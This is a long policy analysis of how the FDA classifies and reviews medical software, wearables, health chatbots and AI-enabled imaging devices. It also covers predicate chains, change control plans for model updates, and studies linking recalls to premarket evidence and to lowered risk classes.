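Some developers did apply for authorisation. Prenosis obtained the first authorisation for an AI sepsis tool through the De Novo route, for software that combines 22 measurements into a risk score, MedTech Dive reported. Bayesian Health submitted its own tool in March 2025 and received 510(k) clearance in April 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The device is in Class II. The FDA's *K250680 · Bayesian Health, Inc* (2026) describes it as an aid that should not be the "sole determining factor" in judging whether a patient has sepsis. This wording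 resembles the fourth condition for an exemption, but the company still had to go through a review.

Opioid risk scores are a less settled case. The FDA's 2022 examples of devices included software that looks for possible opioid addiction in a patient's prescriptions and family history, but the 2026 list omits this example. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* describes NarxCare, a tool whose proprietary scores have never been through premarket review, and cites reports of patients who were refused pain treatment because of them. The article attributes the lack of review to the definition of a device, but in 2022 the FDA counted very similar software as a device, so weak enforcement is at least part of the explanation. Dropping the example does not exempt such tools, because a doctor cannot review the basis of a score without seeing how it was produced.

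### Whoop's blood pressure feature

The Cures Act also excludes software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's general wellness policy treats low-risk hardware similarly, along with low-risk products that promote healthy habits to reduce the risk or effects of certain chronic diseases. Implants and other invasive products do not qualify (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, 2026).

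In 2025 the wristband maker Whoop tested the limits of this policy with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After the user calibrates the band once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff, the band estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. Whoop trained its model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep and compared the results with clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

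On 14 July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop that it was selling an unauthorised medical device. The agency's argument, in the FDA's *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), had several parts:

- Blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing hypertension. The FDA had cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention the disease.
- The feature showed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and Whoop's website advertised "medical-grade" insights.
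- Disclaimers could not outweigh this design, and some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.
- The feature was not low-risk. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needed treatment to prevent a stroke.

Whoop replied that the feature was "a wellness feature, not a medical device", much like tracking a user's breathing rate. In *We Stand by Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, the company added that its app told users not to base medical decisions on the readings. A post on Whoop's forum accused the FDA of "overstepping its authority" and mentioned that the company had obtained 510(k) clearance for its heart-trace feature. Whoop kept the blood pressure feature running.

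The FDA did not have to accept Whoop's disclaimers because US rules define intended use as the maker's "objective intent". Officials can infer this from a product's design, the maker's statements and the circumstances of its sale. In a 510(k) review, however, they have to judge intended use by the proposed label, as with the biliary stents.

In September 2025 the agency went further and announced that blood pressure products did not fall under the wellness policy, because they were not low-risk or solely for wellness. It reversed itself four months later (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Under the January 2026 guidance, a non-invasive wearable can estimate blood pressure as a wellness product if its maker does not present it as a way to diagnose disease or as a substitute for an authorised device, and if its output does not prompt specific medical action. Any values that look like clinical readings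 also need validation.

The FDA closed the case in June 2026. In *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), it cited the new guidance and Whoop's changes to the feature and its labelling, and wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version. It did not concede that the original had been a wellness product.

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considers the new position more faithful to the FDA's own policy, because the agency now looks at what a product is for instead of ruling out a whole type of measurement. That is fair, but the agency's 2025 argument about falsely low readings did not depend on the label, so a new label doesn't answer it. Good validation would answer it, but the FDA does not examine validation before sale. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* stresses that falling under the wellness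 policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

Whoop built a feature to estimate one medical quantity, whereas a general-purpose chatbot will answer a question about a lump or a drug dose just as it answers one about cooking. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the public increasingly uses these systems for clinical decisions, even though their makers tell people not to.

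Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, argue that regulators wrote their rules for software with a specific medical job, whereas people use language models for tasks nobody designed them to do. Even narrower products are hard to classify. Ong and colleagues conclude that a program that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient is not a device in the United States, probably is one in Britain and possibly is one in the EU. They also write that developers keep releasing public apps that meet the American and European definitions of a device without getting approval. EU law has the same weakness because, as Hauglid and Mahler (2023) explain in *Doctor Chatbot*, a product's status as a device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends.

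One possible safeguard is to instruct a language model to comply with the FDA's guidance on decision support. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested this in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, using two popular models that the FDA had not authorised for decision support. Given this instruction and a range of clinical scenarios, both models readily produced the kind of advice that would make a program a device.

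This is good evidence that an instruction alone did not reliably control those models. Newer ones may follow instructions better, and the experiment did not measure how often the public gets such advice or whether it does harm. The exemption depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so a single answer that sounds like a diagnosis does not turn a general chatbot into a device. The researchers' claim that the output violates the FDA's requirements is therefore legally doubtful.

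*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that language models cannot meet the fourth condition of the decision-support exemption, which would rule out chatbots for doctors. A model's explanation of its advice is more output that may not reflect how it reached the answer, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. The objection is serious for doctors, but the FDA's standard is less strict. The agency asks for a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, along with the relevant facts about the patient. A developer could supply these for a narrow medical product but would struggle to do so for a chatbot that takes any question.

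### What the FDA has settled since

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support and wellness products leaves most questions about chatbots unanswered, although the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to promote innovation in AI. The decision-support document mentions AI only as one method a developer might use. The Congressional Research Service notes that the wellness document does not specifically address AI products, and that developers and consumers cannot always tell when the policy covers these products.

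The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, has discussed generative AI too. At one meeting, it favoured overseeing these devices throughout their life, from design to use by patients. At a later one, on mental health products, it discussed how to distinguish wellness products from low-risk devices that the FDA leaves alone and from the riskier ones it regulates.

Consumer health chatbots launched in 2026 therefore come under the general rules. Applied to five hypothetical products, which could all run on the same model, those rules would give roughly these results:

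| Product | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|
| General chatbot whose terms exclude medical use | Not a device, unless its design or marketing suggests otherwise |
| Coach for sleep and exercise | Exempt as a wellness product |
| Health chatbot that explains a user's own test results | Unclear |
| Chatbot that tells users whether chest pain needs an ambulance | Device |
| Tool that lists possible diagnoses for a doctor, with its sources | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis |

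The third product is the difficult one. It advises patients, so it does not qualify for the decision-support exemption. Its maker could claim that it only helps people understand their results, but a user whose potassium is dangerously high will want to know what to do next. If the chatbot answers, it does much the same job as the fourth product.

### Stated purpose or actual use

The best argument for relying on the stated purpose is that a regulator can apply it before a product goes on sale. A company also controls what it claims far better than what its customers type. If foreseeable medical use were enough to make something a device, search engines and medical textbooks would be devices too, because people consult them about their symptoms. A narrow purpose also gives the maker something to test. Ong and colleagues point out that applications with a broad intended use are harder to evaluate,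 and no trial could cover every medical question someone might ask a chatbot.

However, a disclaimer is easy for a maker to add and may not change what people do, as the Whoop users with hypertension showed. Chatbot companies can also learn how people use their products more easily than a stent maker can. Conversations usually pass through their servers, so within the limits of privacy law they could estimate how many people ask about chest pain and what answers they get. A company with those records would find it hard to call medical use unforeseeable. But if knowing about medical use brought new duties, some companies would prefer not to look, so regulators would have to require companies to measure it before imposing those duties.

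A product's stated purpose is a workable test when it enters the market, but a poor one to rely on permanently. Vaginal mesh began as an off-label use, which surgeons could see for years before regulators acted. A sensible rule for chatbots would start with the maker's claims and require a new review once medical use becomes common, without assuming that the whole chatbot must then become a device. For products that combine device and non-device functions, the FDA's existing policy is to review only the device part. It could apply that policy to a chatbot's health feature that has access to a user's records. The underlying model is harder to divide, because the same network answers medical questions and all others.

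Congress allowed the FDA to end the exemption for a particular decision support function if the agency finds, after public comment, that the function is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. But makers of exempt software do not have to report injuries, so the FDA may have to get its evidence elsewhere.

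## AI-enabled devices: clearance by comparison and permission to change later

Most chatbots stay outside the device classes, but by June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale. Most of these devices help doctors read medical images. They use machine learning, in which a program learns from examples, such as thousands of labelled scans, how to turn an input into an answer. The FDA clears nearly all of them by comparing them with older products, as it did with metal-on-metal hips. Unlike a hip implant, an AI device can change after it is sold, because its maker can retrain the model on new data and send every hospital the new version.

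### Nearly all in Class II

Kim counted 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list. Only 16 of them (1.3%) were in Class III, and the rest were in Class II. Of the total, 1,195 (96%) came through the 510(k) route. Kim puts the Class III share at 22% among all devices that needed an FDA review from 2016 to 2024, but comparing the AI figure with that share is probably misleading. The 22% share implies about 800 premarket approvals a year, whereas Dubin and colleagues counted an average of 31 original ones, so Kim's total seems to include supplements for changes to approved devices.

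Kim's main complaint is that the FDA's device types depend on a product's purpose, so the technology inside it hardly affects its class. Software that uses a neural network to outline organs on a scan can belong to the same type as software that lets a doctor adjust its brightness. The five largest types of AI device contain nearly half of all AI devices, and none has special controls that deal with AI.

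Kim argues that this matters because a reviewer cannot check a neural network by reading it. A programmer writes each function in ordinary software for a known reason, but a neural network's behaviour comes from a great many interacting numbers set during training, so reviewers have to test the network to find out what it does. Kim would treat any device that depends on such a model as higher-risk by default. Simpler statistical models would get no extra scrutiny, because a reviewer can examine their numbers one by one.

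The opposing view is that a device's class should depend on the consequences for patients, so a snoring app would not need a clinical trial just because it contains a neural network. In the think-tank paper *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) points out that not all AI is unpredictable, and that mistakes by some unpredictable devices would cause little harm. Coleman would concentrate extra monitoring on devices that are both unpredictable and able to do meaningful harm. This is closer to the 1976 law's test for Class III.

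The FDA also pays more attention to technology than Kim allows. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), all FDA staff, write that the technology informs how the agency classifies an imaging device. Several types of AI device, including software that spots lesions during a colonoscopy, came through De Novo and have their own special controls. Makers of imaging AI often submit a description of the model, details of the training and test data, and results on patients whose scans they did not use for training. If a doctor has to interpret the output, the FDA generally also wants a study of doctors using the software. Kim's statement that the 510(k) route has "no requirements for testing" is therefore too strong.

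It is better to base a device's class on consequences and its special controls on the technology. The FDA was probably right to put most of these devices in Class II, but it has left too many types of them without requirements designed for AI. Judging by consequences might also put some AI devices in a higher class. A possible example is RayStation, which Kim mentions. It was cleared in 2025 and plans proton-beam treatment from a patient's scans.

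### What a chain of comparisons does to the evidence

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, all of them in Class II. The FDA cleared 159 through 510(k) and authorised nine through De Novo. The 510(k) devices cited 141 different main predicates, of which 91 (64.5%) were AI devices.

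The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a device cleared in 2024 could rest on a chain of four predicates, all from the previous ten years. Makers have good reason to look for a predicate, since the FDA took a median of 151 days for a 510(k) submission and 372 days for a De Novo request.

An AI predicate is usually better than a conventional one, because the FDA can compare two AI devices and the new device inherits any AI-specific controls. The chain of predicates may still lead back to a very different device. The FDA cleared WRDensity, which uses AI to assess breast density, in 2020. Kim traced its predicates through AI and conventional products to 1991, where the FDA's records of the chain end.

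A long chain of predicates weakens the evidence, partly because similar technology is a poor guide to how well an AI device works. Engineers can at least get some idea of how a hip implant will wear from its shape and material. But Kim describes an experiment in which researchers retrained the language model BERT several times, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Even a close copy of a good predicate therefore needs its own test.

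Small losses can also add up. Suppose the first device in a chain finds 92% of tumours, and each successor counts as equivalent if it finds at most two percentage points fewer than its predicate. The fifth successor could then find only 82%, even though every comparison succeeded. The two-point margin is invented. An FDA reviewer might notice such a decline, but outsiders would struggle to, because only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity, the share of sick patients a device catches, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears.

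The kind of evidence may also change along the chain. Petrick and colleagues write that testing software on its own, without doctors, provides a benchmark that can reduce the need for clinical testing in later submissions. This avoids repeating expensive studies, but a later device may then depend on evidence of how doctors worked with a different product.

A maker's own data also can't establish how a device will perform elsewhere. Kim cites a review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) of 86 AI systems for reading scans, 70 of which were less accurate on data from outside their development. The drop was five percent or less for about half, but a few lost more than 20%.

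Kim sensibly proposes that an AI device be allowed to claim a predicate only if it performs at least as well as the predicate on recent data that its maker did not use for training. If the FDA ran both devices on the same data, it would catch most declines in performance from one generation to the next. A fixed minimum performance for each device type would be safer still, because it would not depend on how good the predicate was.

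### Did validation before sale predict recalls?

If weak evidence lets bad devices through, devices that their makers validated on patient data should have fewer recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) tested this by matching 950 AI devices with FDA recall records up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

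Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the recall odds of those from private companies. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues read as a sign that the 510(k) process may miss early failures.

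Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorised by August 2024, of which 43 had a recall. Their raw figures point the same way:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

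The difference shrank once the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. Devices with missing information about a study had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as an increased risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the rate was higher. Their statistical method pulls weak effects towards zero, so the true ratio could be higher than 1.39.

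Hardware was a much clearer predictor of recall. Products that combined software with a physical device had 4.45 times the recall rate of software alone, with an interval of 1.92 to 10.66. Many of these recalls may have had little to do with AI.

Both teams worked from the same FDA list and most of the devices overlap, so the 2026 results are not independent confirmation. Both also relied on public documents, and some makers may have validated a device without reporting it publicly. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger. A company with thousands of customers is more likely to hear about a fault, which could explain part of the gap between public and private companies. Lee and colleagues could not count faults that makers fixed through ordinary updates, and devices cleared after 2022 had little time to fail.

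Devices without published validation had more recalls, but it is uncertain how much of the difference is due to the missing evidence. The case for requiring validation does not depend on these figures, because a doctor needs to know how often a device is wrong even if it is never recalled.

Makers' explanations for recalls suggest that most faults were there from the start. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) covers 162 recalls of AI devices. Makers blamed software design for 68 of them (42%) and software changes for only seven, while 37 were still under investigation. Makers have generally kept their models fixed after clearance, so these figures do not show that retraining is safe.

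### When an update needs a new submission

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes it will stay largely the same. AI makers meet this assumption by "locking" their models. A locked model does not learn from the patient data it processes, and changes only when the maker releases a new version.

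*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* notes that a locked model gradually becomes less accurate as hospitals buy new equipment and treat different patients. The FDA's database of injuries and malfunctions can miss this because no one has to report a slow decline. Rules that discourage updates therefore carry their own safety risk.

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), which Hendrix and Daley (2017) discuss, a maker needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) helps makers apply this rule to software.

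For lesser changes, the maker writes a "letter to file". Innolitics, a consultancy, describes this as the maker's own record that it followed the guidance in deciding whether it needed a new submission. The letter doesn't go to the FDA, but the FDA can challenge the decision later, as the National Law Review's *Letter to File or New 510(k)* warns. A security update that affects nothing else is a typical case.

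Retraining a neural network is harder to judge than correcting a formula, where the programmer usually knows which results will change. Retraining may improve the model's average accuracy but reduce it for some group of patients without the maker realising. A cautious maker could submit a new 510(k) for every version, but leaving the model alone is cheaper.

### How a change control plan works

A change control plan lets the maker get permission for future changes when it first applies to sell the device. The FDA suggested the idea in 2019, and Congress authorised it in 2022. The legal basis is section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to The FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown*. The latest guidance for AI devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and covers the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes.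 A plan has three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the changes it expects to make. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, as Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, points out.
2. **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also sets the results that a new version must achieve.
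3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Once it has authorised both, the maker can make a listed change and release the new version without another submission, but only if that version passes the tests specified in the plan. For a change not on the list, the maker must decide under the ordinary rule whether the change needs a new 510(k).

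The device must also keep its intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted model replacement.

Users need to know what has changed, since a doctor used to one version of a program may misread the next. The FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests, the required results and how the maker will inform users, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes the provider defined in advance. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would add change control plans to EU device law.

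### Few devices have a plan

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) reports authorised plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 devices from 2024 that they examined.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If both were right, only 15 of the roughly 600 other devices in the three-year period would have had a plan, even though the FDA issued its first final guidance in December 2024. Almarie and colleagues may have counted some summaries that mention a plan the FDA had not authorised. By either count, most makers still have to follow the ordinary rule for every change.

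The public record of these plans is also incomplete. About 72% of the 43 plans had public information on all four points that Dabek and colleagues looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact and how users would find out. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that, for the rest, a hospital could not fully check what the maker had permission to do. Dabek and colleagues think low use may be a missed opportunity to improve devices, and that makers face barriers nobody has identified. One barrier may be that a plan takes work at the start for changes the maker might never make.

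### One model, three changes

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on CT scans for a radiologist to check. The FDA has cleared it for scanners from two manufacturers. The two changes listed in the company's plan are retraining the model on more scans and adding one named scanner from a third manufacturer. Each new version must find at least 90% of nodules and average no more than one false mark per scan. The company must test each version on scans from patients and hospitals it did not use for training.

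The company first retrains the model on 20,000 more scans. The plan covers this because the software does the same job with the same kind of input. If the new version finds 93% of nodules with few enough false marks, the company can release it. If it finds 88%, the company has to keep selling the old version, even if the new one is better in some other way.

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, have made an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to check that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

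The fixed targets prevent overall accuracy from sliding over a series of updates. The check on groups is weaker because it compares each version only with the one before. As with a chain of predicates, small losses in a group's accuracy could add up. A maker could prevent this by also comparing each version with the original.

Next, the company adds the third manufacturer's scanner. Its images may be sharper or noisier, and the model could misclassify the difference as a sign of disease. The plan can still cover this change because it names the scanner and requires a test on its images. A good average across all three manufacturers would not be enough, since strong results on the old scanners could offset poor ones on the new. Adding a fourth manufacturer not listed in the plan would later require a letter to file or a new 510(k), depending on how much the change could affect the results.

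Finally, the company trains the model to find blood clots in the lungs. The engineering may be much the same, but a missed clot can kill a patient within hours, while a radiologist may follow a small nodule for months. The nodule tests did not measure how well the software finds clots. The plan cannot cover this use, so the company needs a new submission. If the software also alerts doctors to urgent cases, it may belong to a different device type with its own special controls.

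| Change | Can the plan cover it? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more scans | Yes | Meet the original targets on new patients |
| Add the named scanner | Yes | Meet the targets on that scanner's images |
| Add a scanner not on the list | No | Write a letter to file or submit a new 510(k) |
| Find blood clots | No | Make a new submission with evidence about clots |

### Abilities that nobody listed

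Suppose the company replaces its nodule model with a much larger one, trained on many kinds of scans and doctors' reports. The new model passes every nodule test and can also describe fractures, enlarged hearts and clots, which the company did not set out to teach it. The nodule targets would not measure the quality of these other answers.

To write any part of a change control plan, the maker must know what is going to change. It cannot list an ability it does not expect, set a target for a task it has not identified, or assess the harm from a use it has not thought of. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* makes a similar point about innovative medical AI, whose developers often cannot foresee later changes when they apply.

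The company could hide the extra answers and show doctors only the nodules. That would keep the device close to its cleared use and is probably the best solution for a narrow product. But doctors can use even a narrow output beyond its cleared purpose. Kim's example is a Brainomix program that alerts doctors to scans with signs of a stroke, so that they read those scans first. If the alerts are usually right, doctors may start to treat them as a diagnosis, which the FDA did not clear the program to make.

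Makers also have a commercial reason to advertise extra abilities. Almarie and colleagues cite a review that found nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were described as having capabilities beyond their cleared indications. Kim would let the FDA refuse a 510(k) because of uses the maker has not proposed, which would close the gap that the biliary stents exposed. The FDA would need to use this power carefully, or it could block a useful device over something its users are unlikely to try.

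A plan could require the maker to test each new version for abilities outside the cleared use, and to contact the FDA before release if it found any that doctors were likely to rely on. This would make unexpected abilities easier to notice, but the FDA would still need evidence about each new use before deciding whether to allow it.

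## Do higher classes make devices safer? Recall studies and four decades of lowered classes

The hip and mesh histories suggest that stricter review would have protected patients, but a few well-known failures can't show how well risk classes work in general. Several teams have compared recalls of devices cleared through 510(k) with recalls of devices given premarket approval (PMA). In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers (2025) instead followed device types after the FDA lowered their class, to see what happened to innovation, prices and injuries.

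### Most serious recalls involve 510(k) devices

*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) had come through PMA, and eight had been exempt from review. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that the process needed reform.

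Kramer and colleagues note that 13 of the 80 belonged to Class III types. Like the metal-on-metal hips, these 13 had not gone through the review that their class was meant to require. Enforcing the existing classes would have sent them through PMA, but to require PMA for the other 67, the FDA would have had to raise their class.

PMA devices seem to have had far more than their share of serious recalls, even though 71% of those recalls involved 510(k) devices. Dubin and colleagues counted 28,556 devices that reached the market through 510(k) or PMA from 2008 to 2017, and 99% of them came through 510(k). If the route made no difference to the risk of recall, about 99% of recalls would involve 510(k) devices.

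Healio (2024) reports on a study of 157 cardiovascular devices that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2013 and 2022. Again, 71% had come through 510(k), but so had 97% of the new cardiovascular devices that Dubin and colleagues counted.

### What counts as one device

Dubin and colleagues followed each device from the year it reached the market until the end of 2019, which allowed for the fact that older devices have had more time to fail:

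| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

At any given time after launch, a PMA device was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first recall (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.4). For Class I recalls, the ratio was 7.3 (4.4 to 12.1).

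Earlier studies had found the opposite. In one, 510(k) devices had 11.5 times the recall risk of PMA devices. Dubin and colleagues think some of these studies counted PMA supplements, the applications a maker files to change an approved device, as separate devices. One such study counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices in nine years, with a 0.45% chance of a Class I recall, while Dubin and colleagues counted 310 PMA devices in ten years.

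Leaving supplements out creates a bias in the other direction. A cleared device counts as a new device each time it changes enough to need a new 510(k), while an approved device can go through dozens of supplements and still count as one. The FDA also lists any recall under the original approval, even if a later change caused it. The 310 PMA devices are therefore more like product lines, which have more chances to fail. The true ratio is probably lower than 2.7, though nobody knows by how much.

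*Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* (Pellerin, Adamson and Janney, 2020) has a similar problem. It found that 89% of 300 recalled knee implants had come through 510(k), compared with 86% of all orthopaedic devices authorised in the same period. The paper rightly called the difference too small to support a conclusion. Its count of authorised devices includes 925 orthopaedic PMAs, but Dubin and colleagues found only 24 original PMAs in almost the same years, so most of the 925 must be supplements.

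Even a perfect count of recalls would not show whether PMA makes devices safer. Pacemakers need a PMA because they can kill people when they fail, and most wheelchairs are less dangerous however lightly the FDA reviews them. A higher recall rate in Class III may only mean that the FDA put the riskier devices there. To measure the effect of the class, one would have to know how safe the same pacemakers would have been under 510(k).

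### Why recalls are a poor measure of harm

A recall counts as one recall whether it covers a single item or a whole product line. Pellerin and colleagues describe a kneecap implant whose maker recalled 109,386 units after 16 reports of broken pegs, while ten other knee recalls covered one item each.

The recall class doesn't solve this problem. Dubin and colleagues compare the ASR hip, which had a Class II recall, with a surgical stapler that the FDA cleared the same year and that later had a Class I recall. The hip did far more damage to public health. Some harmful products were never recalled. Bayer withdrew Essure, a sterilisation implant, without a recall, and the FDA issued only warnings and guidance about morcellators, surgical tools that can spread hidden cancer inside the abdomen.

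Stricter review could not have prevented every recall. In one analysis that Kramer and colleagues cite, about half of recalls came from design faults that existed before sale and 29% from manufacturing problems. PMA devices also get more studies after approval, which makes their faults more likely to be found, so a high recall rate can be a sign of good monitoring.

### Comparing devices on the same route

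Comparisons within one route avoid some of these problems. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices that received a PMA from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 35% of them had had a serious recall (Craven, 2026, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*). The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the main premarket studies had typically followed patients for only six to nine months.

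Devices with better trials were less likely to have a Class I recall, the most serious kind. These recalls affected 33% of the devices whose main study had no control group, 12% of those compared with earlier patients, and 6% of those with a control group treated at the same time. But most other features of the devices and their studies did not predict recalls. Mooghali and colleagues conclude that regulators need to monitor devices after they go on sale, since review beforehand can't find every problem. Their results also suggest that the quality of the evidence matters more than the name of the review route.

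*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, one of two 2023 studies of predicates in the medical journal JAMA, covers 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. The researchers had predicate data for 127 of them, according to CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, and 44% of those 127 had relied on a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Nearly half of the recalled devices later served as predicates themselves.

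In the other study, devices that cited several predicates were more likely to be recalled, according to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023). This fits the worry about the ASR that familiar parts may behave differently in a new combination. The researchers still defended 510(k) as a source of innovation and competition, but asked for more guidance on the riskier kinds of submission.

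Neither study proves that a bad predicate leads to a bad successor. Some types of device, such as ventilators, are more dangerous than others, so both the old and new versions will have more serious recalls. But a recalled predicate is a warning sign that is easy to check for, and a reviewer could ask for more evidence whenever one appears.

### What happened when the FDA lowered a class

Rogers's study comes closer to measuring the effect of the class itself, because it compares the same type of device before and after its class changed. It covers reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and combines FDA records with 1.2 million patents, insurance claims and injury reports.

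Rogers looked separately at two kinds of change. Twelve types moved from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative, including daily-wear contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. A larger group moved from Class II to Class I, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing. Most of these moves date from 1996 and 1998, when the FDA stopped requiring 510(k) review for long lists of Class II types, which Rogers treats as a move to Class I.

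The main analysis leaves out moves to a lower class that companies had petitioned for. A company may ask for a lower class just when it has a new product ready, and patent filings did jump in the year the FDA announced those moves. Including them could have made it look as if the lower class caused innovation that was already under way.

Injuries and patents also change over time for other reasons, so Rogers subtracted the change in similar device types whose class had not changed. There were three comparison groups:

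- **Matched types**, which the FDA never reclassified and which had similar figures in the five years before the move. Rogers prefers this group.
- **Types with a similar medical use.** For daily-wear contact lenses, these were extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III.
- **Types that the FDA lowered later**, after the period under study.

The table gives the matched group's results as yearly averages for one device type. "Uncertain" means the estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

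| Outcome | III to II: before | III to II: change | II to I: before | II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (uncertain) |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | – | – |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.7 (uncertain) | 0.07 | −0.7 (uncertain) |
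| Deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (uncertain) | 0.21 | −0.4 (uncertain) |

### More products and more competitors

Moving a device type from Class III to Class II more than doubled patents and roughly quadrupled device submissions, and the later patents received more citations. Submissions rose at once, probably because companies had products waiting that had not been worth the cost of a PMA. Patents rose gradually, as one would expect if companies had started new research.

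Companies with little experience of the FDA gained the most. Their submissions rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced firms. A long review is harder on a small company because it has to raise money to survive the wait and has no staff who already know the process.

The moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation but seem to have lowered prices. The price of outpatient procedures that used these devices fell by about 27% (0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which Rogers reports as 32%). The estimate is based on only 15 device types, and it drops to about 13% when human coders, instead of a language model, match the devices to procedures. Prices did not clearly change after moves from Class III to Class II, but Rogers could link only three of those device types to a procedure.

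### Did injuries rise or fall?

Rogers writes in the abstract that "severe adverse events do not increase" when classes are lowered. That is too confident for the moves from Class III to Class II, after which hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each device type. The estimate was about the same size with all three comparison groups but statistically significant only with the matched one. An alternative method in the appendix makes it significant with all three.

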